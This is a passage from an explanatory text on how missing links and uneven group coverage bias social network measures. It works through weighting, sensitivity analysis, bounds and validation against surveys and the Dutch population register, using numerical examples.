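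The weights do not fully correct the bias if the missing members of a group have different friendships from the sampled members. Suppose again that the missing half of group B accounts for 150 of the 200 cross-group friendships, so the dataset has 600 links within group A, 50 between the groups and 25 within group B. The weighted counts are 600, 100 and 100, which give a cross-group share of 12.5% instead of 22.2%. The weights also do not restore missing links between two people who are both in the sample. Hsieh and colleagues add that the method can't correct for a cap on the number of friends, and can only approximate or bound measures that depend on whole paths through the network. A later version of their paper, *Non-representative sampled networks* (Hsieh, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics*.

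### Sensitivity analysis

A researcher who doesn't know the error rates can still ask which rates would change the conclusion. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the conclusion and the measure behind it, such as "members of A have more friends than members of B" and the two mean degrees.
2. List the ways in which the record could be wrong. For most datasets these are the coverage of each group, the retention probability for each kind of link, and the link definition.
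3. Choose a plausible range for each, using surveys or studies of similar data where possible.
4. Recompute the measure across the range. For measures based on link counts, divide each count by its coverage and retention factors. For rankings, add missing links at random in the right numbers, rank everyone again, and repeat many times.
5. Repeat the calculation for each reasonable link definition, such as a minimum of 1, 5 and 10 messages.
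6. Report the lowest and highest values, and the point at which the conclusion reverses.

Suppose a researcher has only the damaged version of the constructed network, with 540 links within A, 100 between the groups and 90 within B. The network looks strongly segregated, and A's members seem to have slightly more friends than B's. The researcher doesn't know whether cross-group links are missing more often, so they try different assumptions about how likely those links were to be retained relative to within-group links.

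| Relative retention of cross-group links | Cross-group share | Mixing odds ratio | Mean degree of B divided by that of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.7% | 19.4 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 16.6% | 12.4 | 1.01 |
| 60% | 20.9% | 7.0 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 28.4% | 3.1 | 1.29 |

The odds ratio falls to 1 only if the relative retention is about 23%, so the finding of segregation would hold even under severe losses. The finding that A has more friends reverses at 83%, so B would be the better-connected group if the record lost just one cross-group link in five and kept every within-group link. A single statement about the quality of the dataset would hide this difference between the two findings.

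To correct the top-10 ranking, the researcher has to decide where to put the missing links. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (2026) addresses a similar problem in experiments whose participants may have unrecorded contacts, and lets researchers specify either the probability that an unrecorded link exists or the number of links they expect to be missing. If the researcher here expects 100 missing cross-group links, each of the 1,500 mixed pairs without a link gets a probability of $100/1500=6.7\%$. If the researcher also restores the 60 links missing within A and the 10 within B, and all links are random within each category, B's expected places in the top 10 rise from about one to about four. Real missing links may cluster on a few popular people, so it is worth repeating the calculation with probabilities that rise with degree.

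Missing links barely affect some measures but severely distort others. *The Robustness of Structural Features in Species Interaction Networks* (2025), a study of ecological networks, found substantial differences between measures when it simulated missing data. It recommends adding and removing links as a routine check.

Marray (2024), in *Estimating Spillover Effects from Sampled Connections*, gives a formula for the reversal point in studies of spillovers, the effect on a person of having friends who received some treatment. If $\hat\beta$ is the estimated effect and $\tau$ the smallest effect that would justify a policy, the conclusion holds as long as

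$$\eta<\frac{\hat\beta-\tau}{\tau},$$

where $\eta$ measures how closely the treated friends in the record go together with those missing from it. With an estimate of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, $\eta$ must stay below 0.5. In a randomised experiment, where treatment has nothing to do with who knows whom, Marray can convert this limit into an average number of missing friends per person. One extra survey question, asking how many friends people have, then shows whether the limit holds. Marray found that 21 of 30 papers on spillovers in three leading economics journals used imperfectly sampled networks, so the question would often be worth asking.

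A researcher can also compute every value that the data allow instead of choosing ranges. If 60% of people work, half of those workers earn above some amount, and the incomes of the other 40% of people are unknown, then between 30% and 70% of the population has an income above that amount. *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) applies this reasoning to networks that record a tie only above a known strength, since many sets of real ties produce the same record. The resulting bounds need fewer assumptions, but they can be wide and can be hard to compute.

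### Checking part of the data against another source

The most direct way to learn the retention probabilities is to ask some of the people about their friendships. Suppose a survey identifies 100 within-group and 100 cross-group friendships among users of a platform, and the platform's data contain 90 of the within-group friendships and 50 of the cross-group ones. The relative retention of cross-group links is then about 56%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 68%. Correcting the damaged network with this interval gives a mixing odds ratio between about 4 and 9, compared with 19.4 before correction. The interval would be wider if a few respondents supplied most of the friendships.

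A survey of this kind should over-sample the minority. In the constructed network, cross-group friendships make up one in seven of an A member's friendships and half of a B member's. If each respondent names five friends at random, reaching 100 cross-group friendships takes about 140 members of A or 40 of B.

Researchers can use the checked pairs to predict the rest of the network, instead of estimating only the loss rates. *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data* (2025) fits a model of who links to whom on pairs whose status is known, then uses it to estimate the probability of a link for every other pair. This adds the assumption that the model is right for the pairs nobody checked.

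The studies described earlier include some validation. The survey by Harris and colleagues tested the group labels but not the links. The comparison of Chetty and colleagues' data with Add Health tested friendships, but only as an average across schools.

Population registers don't depend on who joins a platform. Statistics Netherlands built a network of all 17.3 million people in the Dutch population register on 1 October 2018, including those without any recorded tie. It used explicit rules to define links. Family links, for example, start from a register of legal parent–child relations. On average, each person has 15.7 links to family, 2.4 within the household, 20.4 to neighbours, 32.8 to colleagues and 13.6 to classmates (van der Laan, Das and de Jonge, 2022, *Development of a persons network of the Netherlands*).

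Coverage is close to complete, but the links record opportunities to meet, so many linked colleagues may never have spoken. Friendships that began in a bar or a sports club are missing. The five averages add up to about 85 links per person, while a survey described by Radboud University estimated that Dutch adults know 568 people on average. Even if all linked people knew each other, the register would capture only about 15% of acquaintances.

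Researchers have begun to combine the register with other sources. *Social Networks and Social Cohesion in the Netherlands* (2025) pairs it with a survey of 83,667 people on topics including social contacts and volunteering. *Connectivity and community structure of online and register-based social networks* (2025) compares it with Hyves, a Dutch social platform, and finds that the two networks have similar connectivity, but Hyves has more long-distance ties. This similarity is only modest reassurance, because two networks can have the same average degree and still differ in which group has more friends.

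Documentation takes much less work than validation and lets others do the checks. Meta's *UK Social Capital Atlas*, the public version of the British data, lists which Facebook users it covers, including the 100-friend minimum, so a reader can see that people with few online friends are absent. A fairness study should also report the coverage of each group, the exact link definition, the date of collection, how many people were dropped for lack of a group label, and whether an absent link means that somebody checked for one. Peixoto found that even the few datasets with error estimates usually leave out this last item.

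### Costs and limits compared

| Approach | Cost | Main assumption | What stays uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Repeated observations of the same pairs | Observations miss links independently | Links that every observation misses |
| Weighting | Population size of each group | Missing members resemble the rest of their group | Links missing between people in the sample |
| Sensitivity analysis | A few days of computation | The chosen ranges include the truth | All of the error, though its possible effect becomes visible |
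| Survey or register check | Fieldwork, or access to protected data | The second source is accurate, and the checked people are typical | Errors that both sources share |

Sensitivity analysis is the natural first step because it shows whether the more expensive options are worth paying for. In the damaged network, the researcher could report segregation without a survey unless there was reason to think that the data had lost more than three quarters of cross-group links. However, the comparison of mean degrees reverses at a relative retention of 83%. A survey that estimated relative retention at between 45% and 68% would settle that comparison in favour of B.
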